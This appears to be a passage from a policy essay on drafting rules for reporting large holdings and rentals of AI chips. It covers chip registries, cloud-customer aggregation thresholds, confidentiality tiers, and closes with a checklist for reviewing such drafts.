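The Future of Life Institute's main proposal in 2024 was a registry of large collections of advanced chips, including the individual chips in them. It also wanted chip makers to report large purchases, along with information about the customer. A seller's duty might read:

> A seller shall report any buyer whose purchases in a year, together with those of its affiliates, exceed 1,000 H100-equivalents.

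The institute did not give a size for a "large" purchase. The January 2025 export rule set a much lower threshold than this draft. It required notice before any shipment with a total processing performance of 3.2 million or more, about 200 H100s. Adding up a year's purchases matters because a company that orders 120,000 chips for three cities will probably receive them in many deliveries, perhaps through different subsidiaries.

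Sellers' reports would cover the example company wherever it installed the chips, but the registry, as proposed, would not. The institute kept the 2023 order's definition for its list of large collections, so none of the three sites would be listed if performance were measured in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips at smaller sites would appear only in the sellers' reports and the separate reports by data centers. A drafter who wants to use the registry should apply it to all chips above a certain performance, or to all chips of any owner whose total is above a certain level.

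The institute expects the biggest AI companies to sell their older chips as new generations arrive, and it wants buyers to report significant purchases so that officials can track resold chips. Scher and colleagues would go further, requiring 14 days' notice of every transfer and having inspectors certify the destruction of broken chips. These requirements may suit a treaty between rivals, but they would be excessive for a domestic reporting rule.

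A registry has to rely at first on what owners disclose about chips already installed. The institute proposed that sellers later check the chips' locations by measuring how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. It thought this would need at most a firmware update.

A 2025 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would have required a way to verify the location of certain chips before export. Another House amendment, offered in June 2026, would require the Secretary of Commerce to report which chip security mechanisms the department plans to propose. Both concern exports, so officials would not learn from them about chips that stay in the United States. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which did not pass, would have put advanced chips, cloud providers and frontier models under the oversight of one new office, where officials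 could have compared the different reports.

Confidentiality is a larger problem for a registry than for the other options, because a full list would show where every large group of AI chips is located. Spies or thieves might want that list, since developers keep their models on those machines. The federal proposal was much narrower than a registry, but SIIA, a software trade group, still asked Commerce in its *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024) to explain how it would protect the sensitive data it collected.

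MIRI (2024) suggested three tiers of secrecy. The strictest would cover technical secrets and the locations of finished models' parameters, the middle one would cover information for selected agencies, and the lowest would cover facts that pose little risk if made public. The addresses of training sites probably belong in the strictest tier. An owner's total capacity could go in the middle one, so that other agencies could use the figure without learning where the sites are.

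### Adding up each cloud customer's use

A provider can count a customer's computing at all its sites, whatever the distance between them:

> A provider must add up the computing that a customer and its affiliates use across all of the provider's sites, and report any customer whose total exceeds 10^25 operations in a quarter.

This handles a customer who splits a run over three sites of one provider. It does not by itself handle a customer who uses three providers, and Feldgoise and Dohmen warned in 2024 that developers might be able to do this. Providers could catch such customers by sharing information, as Kryś and colleagues suggest, but competitors have good reasons not to share their customer lists.

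The draft avoids the need for sharing by setting the reporting level well below the model threshold and having officials add up the reports. If the example company rented each site from a different provider, each provider would see about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and report the customer, and Commerce would find that the three reports total 10^26. MIRI (2024) similarly asked for data on customers who use significant amounts of computing but stay below the threshold, because this "may indicate attempts to circumvent reporting requirements".

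US banks follow a similar rule for cash. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add together any transactions they know one person made on the same day. Like a bank, a cloud provider can count only what it handles itself.

The drawback is that the reports would include many ordinary customers. Since bills list only chip-hours, a provider would have to assume the chips ran at peak speed. At that speed, 10^25 operations is 2.8 million H100-hours, or about 1,300 H100s rented for a whole quarter. Plenty of companies that only run finished models rent that many. Asking providers for a name, a total and a contact, and leaving further questions to officials, would limit the intrusion.

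Feldgoise and Dohmen raise a harder problem, which is that American rules on cloud providers do not apply to foreign ones, and the rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 also left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. They expected foreign developers to avoid the reports by moving to providers the rule did not cover, and allied governments to object to Washington receiving information about their companies' models. They advised Commerce to start with identity checks and add model reports only after allies had agreed to matching rules.

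That advice is sound for foreign customers. An American company that rents machines abroad is easier to cover, because a rule based on control can require the company to report the machines. No American hardware rule will cover a foreign developer using a foreign provider, although the EU's model threshold applies if the developer offers the model in the EU.

A customer count would also miss the company in the original example, because that company owns its sites and is not a customer. Such a count can therefore only supplement a rule for owners.

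### A combined draft

An owner's total gives early notice, while a joint-use rule shows which sites belong together. A drafter can use the first to decide who reports and the second to decide what goes in the report:

> (a) A person who controls AI chips with a total capacity above 2 × 10^19 operations per second, in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, must report them each quarter, including chips the person plans to acquire within six months.
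>
> (b) The report must give the total and list each site above 10^18 operations per second, with its address, its chips and the speed of its links to other sites.
>
> (c) The report must identify any sites, including those of other persons, that the person uses or plans to use together to train one model.

Under this draft, the example company files one report that lists 120,000 chips in three cities, the links between them and the planned joint run. If three companies own one site each, all three have to report, since each has 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and each has to name the other two sites. Sites below 10^18 operations per second still count toward the total, but an owner does not have to list them separately. An owner with less than 2 × 10^19 operations per second would need more than about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak.

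Some cases would still fall outside the definition. A project with many small contributors would owe no hardware report, so officials would have to rely on a model threshold. A customer who rents from several providers for a few weeks at a time might not "control" any of the hardware, so officials would have to identify that customer from the quarterly customer totals.

A drafter could also ban deliberate splitting. Federal law forbids breaking up cash deposits to avoid a bank report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares split training runs to that practice. Scher and colleagues would prohibit governments from dividing clusters to escape registration. But such a ban requires proof that a company split its chips to avoid reporting, and most companies with several sites can point to a shortage of power or land. A rule based on a total that stays the same however a company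 arranges its chips would not require that proof.

### A checklist for reviewing a draft

1. Calculate the capacity of one H100 under the draft. If two careful readers get different answers, it needs to specify the number of bits and whether to include sparsity.
2. Look for conditions on place or link speed. Move them from the definition to the contents of the report unless there is a reason to exclude distant sites.
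3. Check whether "and" or "or" joins the remaining conditions.
4. Find out whose chips count together, including those of subsidiaries, landlords, tenants and partners in a joint project.
5. Divide the model threshold by the capacity figure and by 0.4. If the result is much shorter than 120 days, owners below the figure can still train a reportable model in an ordinary run.
6. Apply the draft to three sites of 40,000 H100s with fast fiber, then with 5 Gbit/s links, then with three providers, then with three owners.
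7. Estimate how many people would have to report and how many hours each would need. Ask the same about the officials who will read the reports.
8. Check that the duty covers existing hardware as well as new purchases, and that notice comes before the chips arrive.
9. Make sure the draft specifies who may see the addresses of sites and how long the government keeps them.
10. Name the official who can change the figures, and set a date for the first review.
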